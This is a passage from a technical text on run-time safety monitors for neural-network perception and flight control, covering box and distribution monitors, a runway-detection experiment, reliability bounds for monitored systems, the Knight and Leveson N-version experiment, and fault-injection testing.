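In Henzinger and colleagues' small example, the layer has two neurons. Over five training inputs, the first neuron's output ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second's from 0.27 to 0.39. A new input that produces 0.03 and 0.35 falls inside the box, so the monitor accepts the answer, while one that produces 0.20 and 0.35 falls outside.

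Drawing a separate box around each cluster keeps the boxes tight. If the correct cases form two separate groups, a single box around both also covers the empty space between them, so the monitor would accept values that no correct case produced.

Step 2 matters because one extreme case can stretch a box. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined an image classifier that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Many of these images were outliers that made the boxes much larger. Across 54 test set-ups, leaving out misclassified training examples raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed its false alarms.

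The check is fast because it needs only two comparisons per neuron for each box. If the values fall outside every box, the network is behaving in a way it never did in the recorded cases. However, the check cannot confirm that an answer is correct, because wrong answers can also produce values inside a box, as Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge.

Boxes also don't show what the network has detected in the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes a monitor designed to do this. The researchers trained a network to find the corners of a runway, then used a statistical method to break down its internal signals into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns appeared at similar rates in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite photographs. The researchers took these to represent real features, such as runway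 edges and threshold markings. They attributed patterns that were common in only some sources to visual style.

The monitor treats an image as out of scope unless it finds enough evidence to the contrary. Each pattern on its list can raise an image's score but never lower it. With a list of 34 patterns, the monitor scored a randomly chosen image with a runway higher than one without in about 96% of comparisons. Roughly three-quarters of the patterns represented real features.

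That result is less useful for the landing aid than it looks. The researchers made the images without a runway by cropping out all four of its corners, so the test shows that the monitor can tell whether a runway is present, but not whether it can detect a badly placed corner. According to the same paper, an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position out by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

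### Confidence, disagreement and consistency

The simplest scope monitor uses the network's confidence score. Most classifiers use a function called softmax to turn their raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When an object is unlike anything in training, softmax still divides that total among the known classes, and one class may get nearly all of it. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes an alternative that uses the entropy of all the probabilities, not just the highest one. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.16 bits, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have 1.57, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes. But the entropy is also low when the network is confidently wrong.

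An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. If four of them estimate that the aircraft is within 5 metres of the centreline and the fifth estimates that it is 30 metres away, the monitor can reject the result. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the need to train several networks. It runs one network several times with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary. Both methods detect disagreement, so they miss any mistake that appears in every answer. Networks trained on the same images are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

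Conformal prediction turns past errors into a range around each new answer. For the landing aid, it could work like this:

1. Collect 999 images that the network did not see in training and for which the true position is known.
2. Record the network's sideways error on each image, and sort the errors by size.
3. Take the 950th smallest error, say 8 metres.
4. Report each new position as the network's estimate plus or minus 8 metres.

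If the new images come from the same source as the 999, the range will include the true position at least 95% of the time, however the network works. But the range is equally wide for every image, so the monitor can't use it to identify unreliable estimates. Engineers can make the width vary by dividing each error by an estimate of the image's difficulty, such as the disagreement among the networks in an ensemble, before sorting. The range is then wider for difficult images, and the monitor can reject any position whose range exceeds the limit in the requirement.

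The 95% is also an average, so the range could hold in 99% of clear images and 60% of hazy ones and still meet it if haze is rare. Dario and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zouzou, Ducoffe and others that applied conformal prediction to runway detection.

Consistency checks use what engineers know about the scene. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes two. One records what the labels look like in each region of the training images and flags a detection that doesn't fit, such as a runway in the sky. The other follows objects from image to image and flags any that vanish or change type.

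The runway's apparent width should also grow at a predictable rate as the aircraft approaches. The runway should look 1.5 times as wide from 2 nautical miles as from 3, and an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second takes about 31 seconds to cover the nautical mile between those points. The monitor can detect a jump in the network's box from the runway to a taxiway, but this check would miss the error if the network chose the taxiway in the first image, because the box would grow as smoothly as the correct one.

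### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues compared a domain monitor (the cone rules), a distribution monitor (the four image measures) and a scope monitor (a box monitor) on the same network.

The network was a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. The researchers began with 12,212 synthetic training images made with Google Earth Studio and kept only the 7,868 that were inside the cone. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others to tune it. The 2,212 test images showed another 79 runways. Keeping the runways separate was important because two images of one runway are so alike that a network could do well by memorizing the runway.

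An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a wrong box. A box was wrong if its overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the total area the two covered. A box of the right size would therefore be wrong if it was off to one side by more than about 18% of its width.

The researchers measured three things, each as a share of all images. The safety gain is the share on which the monitor rejects a wrong answer, the residual hazard is the share on which it accepts a wrong answer, and the availability cost is the share on which it rejects a right answer. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of rejected images that the network got wrong.

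| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Domain and distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Domain and scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Distribution and scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
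| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

All three monitors together still miss about half of the errors. The network was right on 79.8% of the images, but the monitors reject about 39% of those, or 31.1% of all images.

A monitor that rejected images at random would score 20% in the last column. The domain and distribution monitors score only slightly higher, while the scope monitor scores nearly twice as much. The network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, so on this test set, whether an image is outside the domain is a poor predictor of whether the network fails. It was a strong predictor in the drone flights, probably because those flights went much further outside the domain.

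Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the gain from combining them is close to the sum of their separate gains. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since adding random rejections would also catch more errors. When the distribution monitor joins the other two, it rejects another 13% of the images, and about 18% of those are errors. The error rate was the same among all the images the other two had accepted, so here the distribution monitor did no better than chance.

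The scoring also counts every error as equally dangerous, although a missing box is only a loss of function and a wrong box is a malfunction. The network found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were right. These figures imply that it drew no box on at least a tenth of the images, which accounts for about half of its errors. In clear daylight the pilot would notice the missing box. The monitors are needed mainly to catch wrong boxes, and the published results don't include how many they caught.

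### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, without changing the recorded position and attitude. The domain monitor could not detect the damage, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows five of the 15 cases, with the monitors' results converted into shares of the wrong and right answers.

| Damage | Network wrong | Distribution monitor rejects | Scope monitor rejects |
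|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% of wrong answers, 100% of right ones | 6% of wrong answers, 46% of right ones |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% of wrong, nearly 100% of right | 12% of wrong, 17% of right |
| Heavy brightness | 60% | 100% of wrong, 100% of right | 34% of wrong, 25% of right |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% of wrong, 94% of right | 27% of wrong, 13% of right |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% of wrong, 22% of right | 16% of wrong, 18% of right |

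In these cases the distribution monitor detects damaged images rather than wrong answers. It rejects almost every image when it detects the damage, and otherwise rejects about as many as it did before the damage. It misses frosted-glass blur, probably because the blur leaves all four measures near their usual values.

Rejecting everything is the right response to heavy noise, since the network is wrong four times out of five. It may also be right in heavy fog, where the network gets 71% of images right, but no pilot should rely on an aid that is wrong on 29%. A distribution monitor can therefore be useful even if it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, as long as it identifies conditions in which the network is too unreliable to use. Dario and colleagues accept losing the network's output in these conditions because images this degraded should be rare.

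Surprisingly, the scope monitor rejects right answers far more often than wrong ones under heavy noise. One likely reason is that the network often finds no runway in a very noisy image. The box monitor examines the signals behind each detection, so it needs a detection to work. Dario and colleagues add that scope monitors are sensitive to whatever disturbs the network they monitor. They recommend removing clearly abnormal images first and using the scope monitor on the rest.

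### Unusual input and wrong output

Guérin and colleagues argued that monitors should not be judged by how well they recognise unusual inputs, because a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about a familiar one. Researchers had mostly used that test for years, assuming that a network does well on familiar data and badly on everything else. Guérin and colleagues defined the model scope as the set of inputs on which the network's answer matches the truth. Two networks with the same training data can have different scopes, so the ideal monitor can differ between them.

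They also pointed out that "unusual" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a standard set of test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Someone has to decide at which step the images became unusual, whereas the network's errors can be counted at every step using the labels.

To see how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, using their knowledge of where every image came from. They tested it with two types of network on 27 mixtures of ordinary and unusual images. In mixtures where the unusual images showed objects from classes the network did not know, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the network. It also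 rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

The monitor that was best at detecting unusual inputs was not always the best at detecting errors, so an engineer who relied on published scores for unusual inputs could pick the wrong one.

Later work supports the distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) aims to detect wrong outputs, and notes that even the training data usually contains images the network gets wrong. The 2026 runway experiment gives more direct evidence. On undamaged images, the network was hardly more likely to be wrong about those the distribution monitor rejected than about the average image.

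Checks for unusual input remain common because the true answers are often unavailable while a system is running, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of 136 studies. Engineers therefore track changes in the data instead of errors. European aviation guidance also calls for the check, which *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta) summarises as mandatory supervision of the operating conditions, including whether they match the training distribution.

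A developer who has labelled images should use them to measure directly how many errors a monitor catches. But nobody has labelled images of conditions that nobody foresaw, and in those conditions a check for unusual input may be the only warning available.

### Failure rates by situation

A monitor can also use the network's record in conditions like the present ones. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", and estimate how often the network succeeds in each. The estimate is:

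> (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

With no trials, this gives one half. As trials accumulate, the extra 1 and 2 matter less, and the estimate approaches the observed success rate. The method also gives the estimate's uncertainty, which is 2 ÷ (trials + 2).

When the situation is uncertain, the method divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the system estimates an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear weather when the network misses a pedestrian, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather.

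Herd and colleagues tested the method on a detector for road scenes. The table shows how often it found people.

| Situation | People found | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The overall figure of 0.65 is a poor guide to driving in fog at dawn, where the estimate is 0.25. That estimate is based on only 22 people, some of whom may have appeared in the same image, so the true rate could easily be 0.1 or 0.4, both far below 0.65.

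A landing aid could use such a table to avoid operating where the estimate is too low or the uncertainty too high. That would improve on the cone, whose limits are based on the definition of a normal approach rather than on how the network has performed. But Herd and colleagues have not built such a monitor, and they leave the link with run-time monitoring to future work.

The number of situations also grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and most would have few trials or none. If the system mistakes clear images for foggy ones, it counts good results from clear weather as results in fog, which makes the network look more reliable in fog than it is. The method gives old results the same weight as new ones, so it reacts slowly if the network's performance changes. It also has no entry for a situation that nobody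 thought to list.

### Language models within monitors

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help build and run monitors. It sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

In one role, the model translates a requirement from plain English into a formal rule, and a tool then turns the rule into a monitor. This happens before the machine operates, so engineers have time to check the result. They would need to check it because a rule can look right and still be wrong, as with the heading rule for taxiing aircraft that raised an alarm during a normal correction.

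In another role, the model predicts what will happen next while the machine is running. In Ferrando's example, a model trained on driving logs detects a pedestrian near a crossing and predicts that the car will probably have to brake. A formal monitor could use this prediction to estimate the chance of a violation before the danger is obvious. The model could also infer missing information when the monitor can observe only part of the system.

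Ferrando wants enforcement to remain formal. If a prediction is unreliable, the monitor should discard it and return to ordinary monitoring. But someone has to build the test that identifies unreliable predictions, which is the same problem as judging the landing aid's network. A safer arrangement would let the language model add an early alarm but never cancel or delay one from the formal monitor. A bad prediction could then cause a false alarm but not a missed detection.

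Ferrando notes that querying a language model may also be too slow for a real-time monitor, and suggests using smaller models or preparing predictions in advance. For example, a landing aid's monitor that takes 50 samples a second has 20 milliseconds to check each one.

### When the monitor learns from the same data

A monitor that learns from data may fail on the same inputs as the network it monitors. The box monitor is an obvious case, because it usually learns from the network's training images and reads the network's signals. If the network responds to a taxiway exactly as it responds to a runway, the signals will fall inside the box and the monitor will accept the mistake. Under the independence checklist, the data and the signals would both count as shared items.

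The domain monitor can also have this problem if engineers replace its rules with a learned program. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes how to train a monitor that predicts from a series of observations whether a system is about to leave its domain. Such a monitor could warn earlier than fixed limits and cover conditions that are hard to write down. But because the monitor is itself learned, someone has to establish when it can be trusted.

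One reply is that a monitor can use the same data for a different purpose. If the training images include no snow, the network may misread a snowy runway, but a distribution monitor built from those images should flag the snow because it is absent from them. The experiment with damaged images supports this, since the distribution monitor rejected every wrong answer under heavy noise even though it had learned its limits from the same images as the network. This works only if the monitor measures something that the problem changes, which it did not do for the frosted-glass blur.

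Engineers can also use separate data for the monitor and the network. Henzinger and colleagues say that a box monitor does not have to use the network's training set. A different team could collect images of other airports, taken with other cameras, and include cases that the network is known to get wrong. The monitor and the network would then share less data, but a box monitor would still depend on the network's signals.

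Another reply is that some learned monitors are easier to verify than a neural network. Under DO-178C, the landing aid's monitor has to meet level A, which looks impossible for a second neural network. But box and distribution monitors learn only their limits from data, and the program that applies those limits is a short list of comparisons that engineers can test exhaustively. Such testing removes most doubts about the code, but it doesn't show that the limits separate right answers from wrong ones, which they did poorly in the runway experiment.

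These replies are strongest for images that are unusual in some measurable way. They don't help when the network mistakes a taxiway for a runway in a clear, well-lit image taken from a normal approach, and its signals still fall inside the box. All the rules pass and all four measures are ordinary, so the monitor misses the error. To catch it, the monitor needs evidence from outside the image and the network, such as an independent measurement of the aircraft's position.

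## Measuring how much protection the monitor gives

Suppose the landing aid gives a dangerously wrong position once in 10,000 hours. Engineers need to know how often such an error will get past the monitor and reach the pilot, so that they can compare that rate with the limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Rushby derived an upper bound on the rate for a monitor simple enough to analyse completely. If a monitor is known to miss some failures, engineers have to measure how many it misses, which requires more failures than most machines ever produce.

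### A bound for a monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby call a monitor perfect if it will never miss a violation of its safety property. Nobody can be certain that a monitor is perfect, so assessors estimate the probability, P, that it is imperfect. If P is 0.001, about one in every 1,000 monitors developed for the same job by the same methods would contain a flaw that could make it miss a violation. This is different from a miss rate, which is the fraction of violations that a particular monitor misses.

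The bound follows in five steps:

1. The function fails dangerously at a rate F.
2. A perfect monitor catches every such failure, so a failure can go undetected only if the monitor is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how often an imperfect monitor would miss, so assume that it always does.
4. The monitor either has a flaw or doesn't, and this gives no information about whether the function will fail in the next hour. The rate of failures with an imperfect monitor is therefore F × P.
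5. A shared part, such as a sensor, can defeat the function and the monitor together. Add the rate of these failures, M, and leave them out of F.

> rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

If F is 10⁻⁴ an hour, P is 10⁻³ and M is 10⁻⁸ an hour, the bound is 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. That is about 900 times lower than with no monitor. The table shows what happens if engineers improve only the monitor.

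| P | F × P per hour | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁸ |

Cutting P from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ makes the bound more than five times smaller, but cutting it again to 10⁻⁵ reduces the bound by less than half. Even with a perfect monitor, the bound is 10⁻⁸, which is ten times the customary limit for a catastrophic failure condition. To get below 10⁻⁸, the designer has to reduce M by separating the parts that the function and monitor share.

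Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple program with strong evidence, such as a formal proof. M is harder to defend. A value of 10⁻⁸ means one shared failure in 100 million hours, which is too rare to observe before the aircraft enters service. British nuclear guidance advises against claiming a probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby argue that M can be smaller because it covers only shared mechanisms, and good design can remove most of those. That is reasonable if the engineers have found all the shared mechanisms, but on G-VATL the link that suppressed the backup warning was hidden in the logic of a third computer.

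The bound is also an average over the monitors that might have been built, but a manufacturer installs one design in every aircraft. With these figures, there is a 99.9% chance that the fleet has only the shared failures, at 10⁻⁸ an hour, and a 0.1% chance that every aircraft carries the same flawed monitor. With the flawed monitor, undetected failures could be as frequent as 10⁻⁴ an hour.

P also says nothing about whether the safety property is the right one, which was the problem on Flight 903.

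### The bound for false alarms

The matching bound for false alarms has the same form:

> rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂

Here P₂ is the probability that the monitor can raise false alarms, and F₂ is the rate at which it would raise them if it can. M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared parts. The function's own failure rate doesn't appear, because only the monitor can raise an alarm.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if false alarms have serious consequences, P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, which is a very strong claim. Testing can relax this requirement by putting an upper limit on F₂. If tests support an F₂ of 10⁻³ an hour, a P₂ of 10⁻³ is enough to bring the product down to 10⁻⁶ an hour.

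That figure would be too optimistic for the landing aid, because noise sometimes trips even a fault-free monitor. The designer has to add the rate of these false alarms to the bound.

To decide whether a monitor is worth having, Littlewood and Rushby multiply each bound by the cost of that kind of failure and add the results. Their sum leaves out correct alarms. With F at 10⁻⁴ an hour, the landing aid would correctly shut down once every 10,000 hours. That rate is ten times the customary limit if losing the aid is a major failure condition. Improving the monitor cannot reduce these shutdowns, so the aid itself has to fail less often.

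### Why two miss rates can't be multiplied

The error rates of the function and the monitor can be multiplied to find how often both are wrong only if their errors are independent. For example, if each is wrong on one input in 1,000, independent errors would make both wrong on one in a million.

That is true only if the two fail independently, and some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard. On those, the function and the monitor each fail 10% of the time, and on the rest neither ever fails. Each then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. But both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the figure from the shortcut. In general:

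> chance that both fail = A × B + covariance

A and B are the two failure probabilities. The covariance measures how much the inputs that are hard for one component also tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 0.000099, which is 99 times the product of A and B, 0.000001. The covariance can be negative if each component does well where the other does badly. Engineers seldom know its value.

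Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids the covariance because P, the probability that the monitor is flawed, doesn't vary from input to input. A hard input can make a flawed monitor fail along with the function, but it doesn't change whether the monitor is flawed. The drawback is that the bound pessimistically assumes a flawed monitor never catches a failure.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

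The best-known evidence against the shortcut comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Their experiment examined N-version programming, in which separate programmers each write a program from the same specification and the machine uses the majority answer. Engineers had often calculated the reliability of such systems by assuming that the programs fail independently.

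Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, work out 240 intermediate results and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each had a different set, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every program.

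Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But their failures coincided far more often than the table's predictions, which are calculated from the programs' individual failure counts.

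| Measure | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | About 126 | 1,255 |
| Inputs on which programs 8 and 20 both failed | 0.3 | 323 |
| Average failure rate of three programs voting | About 1 in a million | About 40 in a million |

The gap in the first row is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. In the second row, program 8 failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, written at the other university, also failed on all of them.

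About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when the computer rounds. Other programmers, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification.

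Voting still reduced failures from about 700 inputs in a million for the average program to about 40 for the average group of three, so a second or third version can be well worth having. But an engineer who had multiplied the programs' failure rates would have expected a failure rate roughly 40 times lower than the real one.

#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected. They said the student programmers had worked without proper development methods, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own later study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

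In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They said UCLA's longer specification left less room for diversity because it prescribed many of the algorithms. Counting identical faults also doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently.

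The reply is convincing on independence, but one objection is stronger for monitors than it was for voting. Mark Joseph, another critic, argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has also failed, since it produces no answer. That is fair for a system that has to keep working, but a monitor only has to detect a disagreement, and two different wrong answers are enough for that. The 1,255 coincident failures therefore probably overstate how often a comparison between two programs would have missed an error.

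The experiment covered one small problem, so its factor of ten cannot be assumed to hold for another machine. Knight and Leveson made the same point, and concluded only that their programs did not fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) modelled the coincident failures and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce them.

The question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. Using language models removes the old objection about cost, but the versions can still share mistakes. Versions from a single model could well share more of them than programs by students at two universities.

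### Monitors that nobody can call perfect

No one can plausibly claim that a learned monitor is perfect. In the runway experiment, the three monitors together missed about half of the network's errors. If a monitor is certainly imperfect, P is 1 and the bound becomes M + F, which is no better than having no monitor. The bound is still true, but it doesn't account for the errors the monitor does catch.

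Could a weaker claim than perfection rescue it? Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, tried one for systems like Sizewell B's, in which either of two channels can shut the plant down. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its chance of failing on a demand is below some tiny number, ε. For a reactor that expects 100 emergencies in its lifetime, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives about a 99% chance that the channel never fails. Their bound is:

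> chance that both channels fail ≤ ε × (1 − P) + A × P

A is the chance that the main channel fails on a demand, and P is now the probability that the backup is not quasi-perfect. If A is 10⁻³, P is 10⁻² and ε is 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. With a backup that might be truly perfect, the same A and P would give a bound of 10⁻⁵.

Most of the difference comes from ε, which is not multiplied by A because the backup's few failures might all occur on the demands where the main channel also fails. A learned monitor has the same problem. If the landing aid fails on one approach in 10,000, a monitor that errs on only one approach in 10,000 could still miss every failure, so a low overall error rate isn't enough to show that the monitor gives protection.

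The engineer needs a different number, q, which is the chance that the monitor misses a failure *given that the function has failed*. Then:

> rate of undetected failures = M + F × q

No assumption of independence is necessary here, because q already includes any tendency of the function and the monitor to fail together. But q depends on why the function fails. Suppose a monitor misses one in 1,000 of the errors caused by glare and half of those caused by a taxiway that looks like a runway. At an airport where taxiways cause 1% of the errors and glare causes the rest, q is about 0.6%. At an airport where taxiways cause 10%, q is about 5% with the same monitor.

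### How many failures a test needs

To estimate the monitor's miss rate, engineers have to observe how it responds to failures. If the miss rate were q, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent failures would be (1 − q)ⁿ. If they see no misses and this chance is below 5%, they can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below q.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed, with no misses | Hours of operation at 10⁻⁴ failures an hour |
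|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300 million |

Showing a miss rate below 10⁻³ therefore takes about 3,000 failures with no misses. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to produce that many failures. A single miss would raise the number required to about 4,700.

Even then, with a failure rate F of 10⁻⁴ an hour, a miss rate of 10⁻³ would leave 10⁻⁷ undetected failures an hour, which only just reaches the customary limit for a hazardous condition. Meeting the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour would need a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, and demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 failures, or 3 billion hours of operation.

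The failures also have to be independent. A camera that takes 50 images a second can record 3,000 wrong boxes in one minute, but if they all show the same taxiway from the same approach, they count for little more than one failure.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Statistical testing can't establish failure rates as low as life-critical systems require, and experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at those rates.

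Successful tests are also weak evidence that a monitor is perfect. Zhao and colleagues found in earlier work that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests did not raise confidence in perfection, because a program with a tiny chance of failure could produce the same run. Evidence for a small P therefore has to come mainly from analysing the program.

### Fault injection

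Waiting for enough failures to occur naturally could take a century, so engineers cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. A simulator can run thousands of these tests in the time it takes to fly a few.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study in which the equipment maker Liebherr-Aerospace and the Technical University of Berlin used the method to test monitors for flight control laws (Ziehm, 2024, *Final Report on Project*). These laws are the calculations that turn a pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces. The team designed 24 simple checks. Some compared pitch, bank or speed with a limit, and others checked that the aircraft responded to the stick in the right direction.

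For *Test Conditions for Evaluation of FCL-Monitor Effectiveness* (Chernetsov, 2023), the team created failures in a simulated jet by either replacing a command with a false signal, such as an elevator command that runs to its limit, or altering the source code, for example by reversing a sign. They kept only failures that would be catastrophic and combined them with different speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres to make 857 tests.

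The team treated a failure as recoverable only if the monitor detected it at least 2 seconds before the aircraft crossed a catastrophic limit, such as 90 degrees of bank. This gives the pilot 1 second to recognise the problem and 1 second to react. When the autopilot is flying, the pilot needs about 4 seconds in total.

Together the 24 checks detected all but two kinds of failure effectively, and a set of 11 did about as well. In the two exceptions, a protection against high speed or steep pitch switched on when it shouldn't have, leaving the aircraft sluggish in pitch. One check should have detected this, but it needed a large stick movement, which the simulated pilot often didn't make. Ziehm assumes that a real pilot would pull harder. That may be right, but the measured detection rate still partly reflects how the team programmed the simulated pilot.

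False alarms were the harder problem. The team ran 1,348 tests without failures, exposing the aircraft to turbulence, gusts and violent manoeuvres, and only nine of the 24 checks performed acceptably. The most severe gust occurs about once in 70,000 flight hours, so a check that tripped in every such gust and at no other time would raise 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ false alarms per flight hour, above the study's limit of 10⁻⁵. Ziehm expects that higher thresholds or longer confirmation times would fix most of the checks, but the team would then have to repeat the detection tests.

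#### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

The calculation in the table assumes that the failures are independent. If a monitor caught 857 out of 857 such failures, its miss rate would be below 0.35% with 95% confidence. The calculation shouldn't be applied here, even to a perfect score, because the engineers chose a short list of failures and reused it under different flight conditions. Ziehm warns that the detection percentage depends heavily on the chosen tests and is only an indicator.

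The team had little to guide its choice of which failures to inject. Its survey of accidents and incidents found none caused directly by a mistake in developing flight control laws, so it assumed that the failures it injected were representative. It also concentrated on ordinary flight, although Ziehm acknowledges that such failures may be more likely at the edges of the flight envelope. A set of failures chosen this way could easily omit one like Flight 72's, which needed two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

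With a neural network, how engineers inject a fault can matter as much as which fault they choose. Suppose they test the landing aid by moving its finished box 50 metres to one side. This is a fair test of a monitor that compares the resulting position with a satellite fix, because that monitor responds only to the position. But it can't test a box monitor, which reads the network's internal signals, because those signals are still the ones that produced the correct box. To test that monitor, engineers need images that make the network itself produce a wrong box. They can search for such images in a simulator, but will find only the kinds of scene it can draw.

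### Recorded flights and ARP6539

Another method is to replay recorded data through the monitor. Recordings capture real sensor noise, gusts and pilot behavior, which simulators only approximate. They are most useful for measuring false alarms, since every uneventful flight provides data on them. Hu and Seiler, for example, used flight-test data from a drone to check the false-alarm probability they had calculated for its fault detector.

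Recorded failures are much scarcer. An engineer could replay the data from Flight 903 to see whether a new monitor would mistake the roll for a fault, and from G-VATL to see how early it would notice the stranded fuel. Every new monitor ought to pass such tests, but each accident is only one case. Designers also know the famous accidents and build their monitors to handle them, so a pass is weak evidence that a monitor would handle the next one. Replaying a recording also can't show the effects of the monitor's actions. If the monitor would have disconnected the aid halfway through an approach, the rest of the recording shows only what happened without the disconnection.

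Aviation has a recommended process for combining such evidence. SAE International's *Validation and Verification Process Steps for Monitors Development in Complex Flight Control* (ARP6539), published in 2017 and reaffirmed in 2022, covers monitors in highly integrated flight control systems. Validation means checking that the monitor's requirements are right, and verification means checking that the finished monitor meets them.

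Ziehm lists the work for a flight-control monitor in roughly this order:

1. Analyse the failures that the monitor should catch and their effects.
2. Write the monitor's requirements.
3. Design it and prepare a simulation in which the aircraft responds to its own controls.
4. Validate the monitor.
5. Write the software requirements, then design and code the software.
6. Verify the result.

The order matters because validation comes before software development. For the landing aid, fault injection at step 4 could show that a monitor with a 20-metre threshold reacts too late near the runway. If the team discovered this only at step 6, they would have to start again from step 2, even if the program met its requirements.

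### When the monitor itself has failed

So far we have assumed that the monitor works. But its hardware can break, and if it fails silently, it looks the same as a working monitor that has detected nothing, so nobody will notice until the function it monitors fails too.

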